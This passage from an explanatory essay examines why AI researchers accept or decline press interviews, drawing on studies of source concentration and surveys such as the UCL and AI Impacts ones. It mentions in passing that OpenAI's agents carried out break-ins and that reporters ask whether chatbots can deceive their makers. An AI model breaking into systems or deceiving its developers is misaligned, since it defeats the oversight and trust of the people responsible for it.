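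The fear of being misquoted is therefore a good reason for experts to be careful about which reporters they trust and what terms they ask for. It would justify declining interviews in general only if articles tended to be better without experts' help.

### Why people's experiences differ so much

Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts, takes almost the opposite view from Habryka. She has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists and does so as much as possible, in a relaxed way, mostly saying what she thinks. The New Yorker called her "an oversharer" and described her incompetent preparations for a dinner party, and she found the coverage accurate and agreeable. She can think of about two cases that felt unfair or unfriendly.

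Grace suggests several explanations, which would lead to different advice. People may expect different things of journalists, so someone else may see a lie where she sees an imperfect summary. In that case, wary researchers could expect less of a journalist who has a few days to understand a complicated subject. People may also differ in how much risk they can tolerate. Grace isn't very worried that a journalist will lie about her, since a journalist could do that without her cooperation, and she has little to hide. An employee with confidential information has more to lose and should be more careful, even if most journalists are decent.

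Or reporters may treat her differently from other sources. She wonders whether her surveys make them cooperative, though she has also talked to them about her dating life and about AI destroying the world. Reporters can probably tell when a source sees them as an enemy, and may then suspect the source is hiding something. If so, Nathan Young's opening speech about terms could cause some of the treatment he fears.

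Grace can't tell which explanation is right. She has always had this attitude, so she has never seen how reporters would treat her without it, and she doesn't go as far as recommending it to others. Her experience is evidence against the idea that talking to journalists nearly always ends badly. But people who get hurt tend to stop giving interviews, so anyone who has given hundreds has probably been lucky.

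### Lending weight to a weak story

Maxwell raised the possibility that readers take an expert's name in an article as a sign that the story has merit, even if the expert spent the call explaining that it doesn't. Maxwell added that without an interview there might be no article. A commenter on Wise's post suggested finding out how far along the reporter is. A reporter who is still gathering information may write something more accurate after a conversation, while one who has settled on the story and wants a sensational quote may distort whatever the source says.

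Researchers have a reason to keep their names out of a weak story, because a named expert makes it look more solid, but this is seldom a reason to refuse to explain the issue to the reporter. Suppose a reporter has a screenshot in which a chatbot begs a user to free it, and asks a researcher how worrying this is. The researcher can explain that chatbots produce such text easily because their training data is full of science fiction, and ask not to appear in the story. Fiona Fox's press office sometimes persuades reporters to drop weak stories by answering their questions.

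A commenter on the Centre for Effective Altruism's post recommended another tactic for the subject of an article, which is to email a single sentence so that the reporter has to print that or nothing. This protects the source but teaches the reporter very little. A journalist who replied to Wise preferred to speak in person or by video, partly because it is harder to ignore guidance from someone who has given up their time.

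### Strategic silence

In journalism, "strategic silence" usually refers to decisions by editors. According to Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am*, victims' relatives, police agencies and researchers have pressed newsrooms to play down the names and ideologies of people who commit mass crimes. Donovan and boyd, in *Stop the Presses?*, examine how professional codes helped make American coverage of suicide and white violence more responsible. They want newsrooms and internet platforms to go further and practise "strategic amplification", taking responsibility for what they spread as well as what they leave out.

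A denial can spread a rumour, as boyd (2018) explained to journalists in *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, conspiracy theorists began calling witnesses "crisis actors". They used fake social media accounts to ask journalists whether this was true, hoping for a denial. The denials brought the phrase to people who distrust the news, and searches for it spiked. Few other pages used the phrase, so people who searched for it found what the conspiracy theorists had written. boyd calls this shortage of other pages a "data void", a term she takes from Michael Golebiewski of Bing.

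An expert who denies an obscure rumour about AI could also draw attention to it. But data voids are also a reason to publish, because search results will mostly show what the people who started the rumour wrote until someone better informed writes about it.

The reporters interviewed for Phillips's *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018) were torn in the same way. Phillips spoke to 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mainly about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. As soon as reporters had listed the dangers of publicity, they would explain the dangers of doing nothing. Worse information might take the story's place, or a reporter who understood it less might cover it first. Phillips recommends asking whether a story has passed a "tipping point" by spreading beyond the community that started it. If it hasn't, and covering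 it would do no other good, she advises reporters to leave it alone. If it has, she wants them to bring in subject experts to write or advise. A researcher who cites Phillips as a reason to ignore questions about a rumour that millions have already seen is therefore contradicting her advice.

A researcher who declines to comment withholds only their own comment and, unlike an editor, cannot keep the story out of the paper. *Dilemmas, Choices, and Consequences*, a study of advocacy groups, treats strategic silence as an option for sources as well as editors, and notes that scholars have neglected it because they assume groups want attention. Groups that stay silent give up a good deal, including the chance to change the debate, raise money and gain legitimacy with politicians. An AI safety organisation that wants new laws would lose more by staying silent than a professor would.

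Phillips (2024) later worried in *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* that some newsrooms had learned the lesson "a little too well". They had stopped reporting many of Donald Trump's most outrageous claims, so people outside his base knew less about what he was saying, while the claims kept circulating among his supporters. Millions of people also got their information from platforms such as TikTok, where a newspaper's restraint makes little difference.

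CEA gave its members a milder version of the same advice, to avoid repeating misconceptions. One commenter on its post told them never to say that people wrongly think the movement is a cult, because a journalist would probably print that. A journalist later quoted the comment, including the line about a cult, in an article about the movement's fear of publicity. The advice about wording was still sound, and people can follow it while talking to reporters every day.

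### What a short article leaves out

In 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) argued against using the mass media because complicated ideas lose something when they are shortened. Its paper *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* uses "fidelity" to mean how much of an idea survives the telling. People can cover many ideas in depth, ask questions and change their minds in a long conversation, but they can do none of this in a political argument on Twitter. CEA's *Models of Community Building* concludes that fidelity "pulls away from" mass media and towards meetings in person and careful research pieces.

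The 2017 post's main example was "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument, which involves questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job, filled a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. The press ran it under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

CEA feared that such coverage would do lasting damage. It borrowed a model from Owen Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. Publicity that only makes an idea better known may win some supporters quickly but reduce the number who could ever be won over. CEA assumed that many people would like the ideas if they understood them. Arepo replied that CEA had offered anecdotes instead of data, and that diluted ideas can do good. Arepo thought the animal rights movement and the habit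 of eating less meat had both helped animals, though both differ from what the philosopher Peter Singer originally argued for.

Claims about AI risk are easy to distort in this way. A researcher may think that a catastrophe is unlikely, but likely enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent it. An editor can turn that view into a reassurance or a prediction of catastrophe by cutting half of it. Nathan Young thinks that reporters try to make every sentence defensible, and so avoid sentences with "maybe" or "perhaps" even when the whole story depends on one. One of his readers wondered whether to refuse comment on anything he wasn't completely certain of, because the journalist would make him sound certain anyway.

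If all careful researchers declined to comment, reporters would hear only from people who are certain or don't mind sounding certain. Some doubts can also be stated in a sentence, as briefly as a prediction. Andrea Baronchelli, for example, said that OpenAI's information did not show how likely its model was to cause harm. Researchers who need ten minutes to explain their views have good reason to turn down a thirty-second television slot, but they could offer to do a podcast instead.

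### Better uses of the time

Preparing for interviews takes practice, and CEA expected only some people to find it worthwhile. A researcher who spends an afternoon preparing for and taking a call may get one sentence in an article, which does little for most scientific careers. That is a good reason for one person to decline, especially when others could say much the same thing.

Declining works less well as advice to a whole field. Wise thought caution might have made sense for each organisation, but admitted that it had made the movement miss opportunities to explain its work, and that many outsiders were confused about what the movement stood for. Leaving a few people to speak to the media is also risky. Arepo complained that the movement had centred its publicity on two of its founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and that Bankman-Fried was one of the few other members it had encouraged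 to talk to the media.

Spokespeople also take time to manage. According to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the Centre for Effective Altruism set out in 2025 to build a network of them, but limited the work when it found how much coordination they needed. It had hoped to have seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three.

### Publishing without a reporter

Researchers can also reach the public directly. During the FTX affair, Habryka wrote his views in forum posts and comments. He thought one or two articles had quoted them and was content with the results. Maxwell suggested answering journalists' questions in a public thread, an idea he credited to Wei Dai. Researchers would have time to think, readers could check quotations against the original, and fewer journalists would need to ask the same question. Both methods guard against misquotation and, unlike silence,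 give reporters something to use.

By 2026, people who wanted to warn the public about AI were relying heavily on reaching it directly. Some write newsletters, which reach readers without an outside editor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent most of its history on technical research but has turned to the general public, most visibly with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Other AI safety groups have been signing up people who make online videos, according to *AI doomsday projections*, an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project. Some of these groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others want people to realise that time to act may be running out.

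The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also changed course. Shakeel Hashim, who later joined Tarbell, became its head of communications in 2022. *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA communications at the moment* gave "advocating for AI safety in the press" as an example of the team's work. By 2026, CEA was considering how to pitch stories to the media, as well as investing more in its own podcasts and social media.

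People who publish directly control every word, but they give up the chance of an independent check. A reporter can provide one by taking MIRI's claims to a sceptical professor. The article about video creators, for example, reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. It also reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Yudkowsky would dispute the first claim, and safety groups would surely object to the second, but someone who watched only the groups' videos might never hear either.

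A researcher who avoids newspapers still faces pressure to shorten arguments on social media. *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA* is by someone who used to work on growing technology products, where the rule was to remove "cognitive friction" so that users would feel something instantly and share it easily. Careful arguments need readers to slow down, and the writer worried about how they fared on Twitter and TikTok. A researcher who refuses interviews because they are too short should therefore prefer a book or a newsletter to a one-minute video.

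Reporters still need to ask questions when material has been published. The journalist who replied to Wise pointed out that the movement's podcasts, documents and forum posts were already public and quotable, but that there was far too much to digest before a deadline. A bad journalist could cherry-pick, and a hurried one would get only a fleeting impression. The journalist asked sources to be "a guide not a gatekeeper", preferably in conversation.

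## The view that the problem is who gets asked

Some scholars who study the press think the problem starts with whom reporters contact, before the question of whether researchers should answer even arises. In their view, reporters covering AI quote plenty of experts but keep going back to the same few, who often have ties to technology companies or were already famous. If these scholars are right, training reluctant researchers to give interviews does little good, because reporters won't contact them.

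### The same few academics

The Reuters Institute at Oxford published some of the first counts in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the British articles it studied in 2018 relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Reuters Institute, 2019) examined which academics get into the news. Its researchers used Google Scholar citation counts to list the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name, going back to 1980. The ten most mentioned academics in each country accounted for 77% of the British mentions and 70% of the American ones. More than half of the people on each list had never appeared. Being highly cited made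 no measurable difference to how often an academic was in the news.

Academics with a job at a company or another tie to one made up 16% of the two lists but received 65% of the mentions. Company press offices probably explain some of this, since they regularly offer reporters stories and people to quote. But companies had also been hiring academics who were already well known. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. Reporters might have called these academics even without the company tie.

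Only 18 of the 300 academics on the lists (6%) were women. They received 6.7% of the mentions, so overall the imbalance in the news mostly matched the one among highly cited researchers. In Britain, reporters made the imbalance worse, giving the ten women on the British list 1.4% of the mentions there.

Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to the same sources because these are quick and reliable, while new ones take time to find and may say nothing usable. A broadcaster who finds somebody with "a plausible manner" may keep using them for too long. Some reporters also took quotes from other outlets' articles, so one interview could put the same researcher in several stories.

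The researchers therefore blamed journalists' working habits more than scientists' reluctance. Their figures can't really separate the two, because they counted how often academics were mentioned, not how often they were asked. Some of the academics who never appeared may have turned down a dozen reporters, and only they could say whether anyone had asked. Refusals and habit also reinforce each other. A reporter who tries someone new and gets no reply before deadline will call the usual person, and will probably call that person first next time.

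*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes the same habit in Canadian newspapers between 2012 and 2021. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most cited critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists hardly appeared. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it. Dandurand and colleagues reply that such people have staked their careers on AI's success, and that many are entrepreneurs as well as researchers.

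Bengio is an awkward example for Dandurand and colleagues because his change of mind shows that reporters' favourite experts won't always say what suits the industry. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and he has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. Dandurand and colleagues object to that as well, because they think the letter drew attention to alarming visions of a distant future. They can consistently complain that a single scientist has too much influence whichever side he takes.

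### Coverage since ChatGPT

Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, found a more even balance between business and science in Germany. They collected 905 articles on the subject from ten newspapers and magazines, published between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the start of April 2024. Software picked out the names, and the researchers coded by hand each person quoted on the technology. People from business made up 30.1% of the 1,247 appearances and scientists 29.8%. When the researchers moved scientists whose work depends on organisations with an interest in AI, such as Google DeepMind, into the business group, business led by 34.4% to 25.5%. They warn that some of those organisations may not be companies.

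The quotes came from more than a handful of people. Of the individuals quoted, 83% appeared only once. The other 145 supplied about 43% of all appearances, so the coverage was less open than the 83% figure suggests. Elon Musk and Sam Altman together accounted for only about 5% of appearances.

The Oxford researchers started from a list of eminent academics, while Lüders and colleagues counted everybody, including novelists and people describing how they used ChatGPT at work. The two methods would give different results for the same newspaper, so the studies don't show that reporters have broadened their sourcing since 2019. Meißner, in *Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'*, also studied how German media covered ChatGPT and concluded that industry voices clearly dominated.

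The quoted experts' areas of expertise may matter more than their employers. Lüders and colleagues found that 41% of the experts had practical skill in building AI systems, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Another 25%, including lawyers, ethicists and psychologists, assess AI's effects on society. Only 20% were researchers who study how the systems work and where they fail. These researchers are best placed to check a company's technical claims, so they are the experts a reporter with a leaked safety test needs. The study's two coders sometimes disagreed about which group an expert belonged in, so the percentages are approximate.

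The New York Times leaned much further towards industry. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined its AI coverage from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Many of them were presumably the subjects of the stories, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the newspaper's independent comment came from industry. Barakat's observations about wording are more telling. The newspaper described people from industry as "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and it tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics whatever they had said.

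The tone of coverage does seem to vary with the choice of source. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published in the year before July 2022. The coverage was cautious on the whole, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This may be partly because reporters don't look for a critic when they are writing a positive story about a product launch.

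In *Mujeres que hablan sobre Inteligencia Artificial en la prensa digital española (2017-2021)*, Sainz de Baranda Andújar, Gai and Franco (2026) found that 38% of about 4,100 AI articles on four Spanish news sites had no source at all. In the rest, fewer than one source in four was a woman. Reporters turned to women more for stories about equality, education and culture, and to men more for stories about robotics, economics, politics and software.

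None of these counts goes past the beginning of April 2024, so even the studies published in 2026 can't show whom reporters have been calling since AI agents became major news.

### What AI researchers worry about most

Quoting a few people would matter less if their views were roughly those of their colleagues. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* to find out what those colleagues think. The team, at University College London (UCL), listed about 165,000 people who had posted AI papers on a large public repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a questionnaire to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

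The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, about 4% of the people invited. The survey was in English, offered no payment and drew 77% of its respondents from universities and research organisations, so it is weaker evidence of what company researchers think. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. This could have biased the results in either direction. An invitation from a department that studies technology and society might attract people who care about bias and privacy, but people who fear extinction also want to make their views known.

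When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and whether they can stop it if it doesn't, came to 4.0%. Some answers may have been counted in both of these categories, so together they make up at most 7.4%.

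O'Donovan and colleagues think people in AI safety pay too much attention to long-term, speculative risks, and that the 3.4% figure for extinction should correct this. The figure does show that scientists who warn of extinction don't speak for most of their colleagues when they rank it as the top risk. But no worry came close to a majority, and scientists gave the most common answer only about three times as often as extinction.

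Asking people for their greatest worry also doesn't measure how probable they think each danger is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that fake videos will disrupt elections may well name the videos, which she sees every week. Most homeowners would name the mortgage before a fire as their greatest worry about the house, but they still buy fire insurance. Another researcher might think extinction very unlikely and name it anyway, because nothing could be worse. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to report that 97% of AI researchers see no danger of extinction, since the survey didn't include that question.

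The answers are also more than two years old, and predate the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and the company's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Such events could change people's answers, since researchers in the survey who believed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who did not). In 2024 about half thought it inevitable, and if more do now, more may also name extinction. But opinions can change slowly. When Katja Grace asked AI researchers about the probability of extinction in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was at least 5% each time, although AI changed a great deal over those years.

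### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Grace runs her surveys at AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals answered one of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes that survey in full. Half of those asked put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 5% or more. In January 2024, news headlines shortened this to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

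Some researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarm, and three of them described how they had responded to their invitations in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored hers because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them presupposed the existential-risk point of view, and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

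Nobody can tell what the people who didn't answer would have said, as with an article that quotes no expert. Mitchell suspected that choices like hers skew the results towards junior researchers, who get less email, and towards people who are keen to give their views. She was right that senior people answer less. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invited researchers in general.

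Grace replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her team had written to every researcher it could find an address for at six publication venues, about 20,000 people, and 15% responded. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 to give people without strong views a reason to answer. Extinction did not come up until the third page, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn about AI, and their median estimate was also 5%.

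This is a good answer to the suspicion that enthusiasts produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because it cannot show what people who refused on principle would have said. Grace thinks there are few such people. In her 2024 survey she let people who declined explain why, and two of the twelve who gave a reason objected to what such research might lead to. Twelve people are far too few to settle the matter. But suppose that a tenth of the non-respondents in 2023 stayed away because they thought the risk was nil, and that the rest would have answered much as the respondents did. The median for all 20,000 people would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile of responses. Grace reports that this answer is still 5% for one set of extinction questions. Refusals on principle would have to be much more common to change the headline figure, unless the people who were merely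 busy also differ from those who replied.

The meaning of the 5% figure is less certain than the fairness of the sample. Grace admits that researchers' predictions shift with the wording of a question, and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to other disasters. In another study she cites, one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". She doubts this result would hold up widely, but she too says the forecasts are rough estimates. Dietterich thinks few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis and wants funders to pay for some. Grace also wants more dedicated analysis.

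O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey for a different reason. They think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace answers that the UCL survey had a much lower response rate and doesn't appear to have measured who didn't respond. She has the better case on sampling, but the UCL survey's open question let people raise their own worries, such as hype, which a list of extinction scenarios would not have covered.

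The two results are compatible, because the typical AI researcher may well see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction and still worry more about misuse. The field sounds preoccupied with extinction if a reporter cites only the 5%, and untroubled if the reporter cites only the 3.4%.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other experts

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors think the wrong experts dominate the debate. According to the university's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they accuse technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising it with talk of catastrophe, and blame reporters for inviting them. The public then hears less about discrimination by algorithms, exploitation of workers in poorer countries and AI-generated images of child abuse. Jecker points out that most people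 in the industry needn't fear that a sexist algorithm will refuse them a loan. Dandurand and colleagues similarly say that coverage of the pause letter overshadowed harms AI was already causing.

Their own count of Canadian articles can't support this, because it ends more than a year before the letter. Other counts fit the charge poorly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a comparison of AI coverage in different countries, found that news outlets gave most emphasis to social, economic and environmental risks. In the German newspapers that Lüders and colleagues studied, experts on AI's social and ethical effects became more visible just after the letter came out, and from July to September 2023 they were the most quoted kind of expert. The letter may have had nothing to do with this, but it evidently didn't drive them out of the papers. (Nor do warnings of extinction seem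 to distract readers from present harms, judging by the experiments that the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes.)

The charge is more plausible for a single article. If a reporter has room for two quotes and uses one from a scientist who fears extinction and one from an executive who dismisses the idea, there is no room for a quote about the use of AI in loan or parole decisions.

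People who defend the warnings answer that the warnings come from leading scientists. A reporter who quotes Geoffrey Hinton or Bengio is quoting an expert, not a mere celebrity. Jecker's complaint about conflicts of interest is reasonable when a chief executive talks up the power of his own product, but it fits the two scientists less well. Bengio had more to gain professionally from public enthusiasm for AI than from a pause.

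Their standing is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but it doesn't make them representative of the field or experts in employment law. The reporter's usual pairing of an optimist with a pessimist also misses a view that many scientists hold. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Luye Bao and others in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. These scientists are easy to overlook because they fit neither role.

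Newsrooms could easily check whom they tend to quote. A British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that their outlet had begun recording the gender of the people it quoted, because "you always end up going back to certain people". Outlets could also record experts' employers and fields, and the names of those who didn't reply.

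## Why researchers decline: what surveys and workplace rules show

Newsrooms rarely reveal which experts turned them down, so most evidence about why researchers decline comes from asking researchers. In some surveys, researchers say what puts them off talking to reporters. Others record researchers' rank, attitudes and experience to find what the willing ones have in common. The two methods can produce very different results, because a worry that nine in ten scientists share cannot explain why some of them talk to reporters and others don't.

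### AI researchers in Flanders

The study closest to the subject is a small one from Belgium. In spring 2024, Vandenbroucke, Smets and Peeters surveyed AI researchers in the country's Dutch-speaking north for *Science communication and AI in Flanders* (2024). They wrote to 426 researchers, research institutions and university communication offices. A research funder also circulated the questionnaire, and researchers passed it on to one another. Nearly all of the 130 respondents were PhD students, postdocs or professors.

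Only 26 respondents (20%) had appeared in the Flemish media to talk about AI. The biggest obstacle was a lack of invitations. Half of the respondents said they had not yet had the chance, 28% had no interest in appearing, and 7% worried about damage to their scientific reputation. Some lacked the time.

Of the 130 respondents, 104 had never appeared and 65 had not been invited. If all 65 were among the 104, as one would expect, then more than three in five of those who had never appeared had not been invited, and so most of them had probably never declined anything. This supports the scholars who think reporters ask too few people.

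Researchers do have some control over whether reporters find them, though. Science journalists told the team they increasingly look for experts on LinkedIn. Among researchers who discussed their work on social media, 28% had media experience, compared with 12% of those who didn't use social media. Some may have started using it only after appearing in the news. But half of the non-users said social media didn't interest them, and such researchers may never get a press request to decline.

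Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who care about science communication are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The true share with no interest in the media is therefore probably higher than 28%. Vandenbroucke and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't representative, but think they can still draw meaningful conclusions because it varies in age, gender, position and institution. That variety doesn't remove the bias, because the professors and students who answered may all be more interested in science communication than those who didn't.

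Respondents who considered themselves experts in AI were more likely to have appeared, while gender, age and academic position made no measurable difference. Only 26 respondents had appeared, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result about expertise is plausible because AI is a broad field, and someone who works on compressing neural networks may not feel entitled to say whether a chatbot can deceive its makers. Reporters often ask for that kind of comment. Peters (2014), in *The Two Cultures*, cites a survey of 1,069 German researchers in which 44% said their latest conversation with a journalist had been about their general expertise rather than research or its applications.

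### Media training

Universities and press offices often propose media training as the remedy. In Flanders, 43.5% of the researchers who had taken some (10 of 23) had appeared in the media, against 15% of those who hadn't (16 of 107). These groups are small, and Vandenbroucke and colleagues could not tell whether the training or the media appearances came first. The gap could exist even if the courses taught nothing, because universities may well offer them to professors whom reporters have started calling, and researchers who already want to be on the radio are the most likely to sign up.

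People who take the courses tend to like them. Of the 23 in Flanders who had taken training, 87% said it had helped them prepare, and the rest said it had made no difference. New Zealand's Science Media Centre (2025), a counterpart of Fiona Fox's office in London, reports that 93% of researchers who attended its workshops rated their later dealings with the media as positive. But the Centre was surveying its own participants, and the figure was also 93% among researchers who had contributed to its expert reactions. Neither figure shows how the workshop participants would have fared without a workshop.

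Most of the Flemish researchers (72%) expected training to help them explain AI at least somewhat, but few had taken any. Their reasons were a lack of time, courses at their institution, or interest. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper advising researchers who work on language technology, suggests holding training sessions at conferences, which would address the first two problems. If a session had more applicants than places, the conference could assign places by lottery, then compare how many people with and without a place spoke to a reporter over the following year. That would give training providers much better evidence of the training's effect than they have now.

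### The fear of misquotation

Scientists in other fields have answered similar questions in much larger numbers. In 2008 Hans Peter Peters and colleagues published a survey of 1,354 biomedical researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All worked in epidemiology or stem-cell research and had published at least two papers in their field between 2002 and 2004, according to *Study: Scientists Leave the Ivory Tower* (2008), an announcement from Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre that led the work.

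Nine in ten scientists surveyed were concerned about the risk of being misquoted, and eight in ten about the unpredictability of journalists, according to *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals*, a summary by CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Yet 69% had dealt with the press in the previous three years, and 30% had done so at least five times, as the science journalist Ed Yong (2008) reported in *Scientists heart journalists?* Of their latest media appearance, 57% were mostly pleased and 6% were mostly dissatisfied.

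So at least 59% of the sample must have feared misquotation and spoken to a journalist anyway. The fear may well make scientists careful about what they say, but it is too common to be a good explanation of which scientists stay silent.

Rank was a better predictor of media contact, and the researchers with the most contact tended to hold management posts and publish a lot. Peters concluded that the press expects certain people to talk, however they feel about it, and that "subjective attitudes only play a secondary role". A count of contacts can't rule out another explanation, that reporters call the head of the laboratory first.

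Epidemiology and stem-cell research are also constantly in the news, so their 69% is a poor comparison for the 20% in Flanders, where the question covered only media appearances about AI. Researchers in other fields seem to use the media less. Wilkinson and Weitkamp (2013), in *A Case Study in Serendipity*, surveyed 504 environmental researchers whose papers had featured in a European policy newsletter, and received 149 replies. Of those who answered the question, 39% never used television or radio to tell non-academics about their research.

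Peters's respondents were happier with coverage of their own work than with science coverage in general. Yong suggested several reasons, including that scientists become indignant about bad articles but soon forget accurate ones. Researchers who have never given an interview know journalism only as readers, so they may expect worse treatment than their colleagues have had.

### What colleagues and employers expect

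In *Predictors of media engagement* (2025), Dumitrita Voicu, a media researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, tried to predict which scientists would be willing to deal with journalists. She used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, on social pressure, and on whether they think they can do it. Between October 2020 and February 2021, she invited 1,835 materials scientists in Germany to take a survey, and 225 completed it. Of these, 9% said they were very likely to approach the media in the next six months. The share was 32% among those who had dealt with journalists in the previous five years and 1% among those who hadn't.

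Voicu then estimated how each factor changed the odds that a scientist would be willing to do media work, holding the others constant. The odds roughly doubled with each extra point, on a five-point scale, in how strongly scientists felt that peers and advisers they respected expected them to do it. Seeing colleagues do such work made no measurable difference. Scientists with recent media contact had odds 2.8 times as high as those without it. A better opinion of media coverage also went with greater willingness, but confidence in one's own skills stopped being statistically significant once Voicu allowed for the other factors.

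She also reports that the odds were 57% higher for scientists who saw their organisations as supportive. But her respondents rated how important support such as training and encouragement from advisers was, not whether they had it. A scientist who already plans to contact a journalist has more reason to want that help. The survey also asked about starting an interaction, so it offers little evidence about the more common case in which a reporter gets in touch first, and plenty of scientists would answer a reporter they would never have approached.

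The largest American survey also suggests that employers affect scientists' willingness to engage with the public. In *Are Productive Scientists More Willing to Engage With the Public?*, Bao, Calice and colleagues set out to test the common belief that public work takes time from research. They surveyed scientists at 30 land-grant universities, public institutions with a traditional duty to serve their states, and received 5,208 responses. Scientists who published more were slightly more willing to take part in what the team calls public scholarship. Those who were confident in their abilities or had incentives from their employers were also more willing.

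Public scholarship includes interviews with journalists, opinion articles, public meetings and meetings with policymakers, according to the Morgridge Institute for Research's *Scientists more likely to engage with the public when supported*. A professor who enjoys advising legislators but avoids reporters could therefore score well on a measure of it. The institute also quotes Mikhaila Calice, one of the researchers, as saying that younger faculty without tenure seemed keen to engage but often felt that the culture of their laboratory or institution didn't support it.

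Researchers may underestimate how much their colleagues value public engagement. More than half of land-grant faculty consider it a high priority, but fewer than a quarter think their peers do, according to UMass Amherst's *Land-grant University Faculty Seek Wider Public Engagement from Colleagues*. If peers' expectations matter as much as Voicu's results suggest, a department could make its members more willing to talk just by surveying them and sharing the answers.

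Scientists also seem to fear punishment from colleagues more often than they receive it. In the five-country survey, 42% worried about criticism from their peers. In *Scientists and the Mass Media*, a blog post on the results, Bee (2008) notes that junior researchers were somewhat more concerned than senior ones about how their heads of department might react. But Peters reviewed surveys from Europe, Asia and the Americas and found that most scientists had received positive or neutral reactions from peers and superiors after appearing in the media, and hardly any criticism.

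Experts who already speak to the press worry about different things. Larsson, Appel and colleagues (2019), in *Medicine and the media*, invited 600 medical experts whom newspapers had quoted, and 118 replied. Most said that headlines and short deadlines were obstacles, but most didn't consider colleagues' opinions an obstacle. One member of a discussion group disagreed and expected "a tough time" from colleagues, who would scrutinise every statement. The invitation list would not have included experts who had already stopped speaking to the press because a colleague disapproved, so the study can't show how many there are.

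### Trust in journalists

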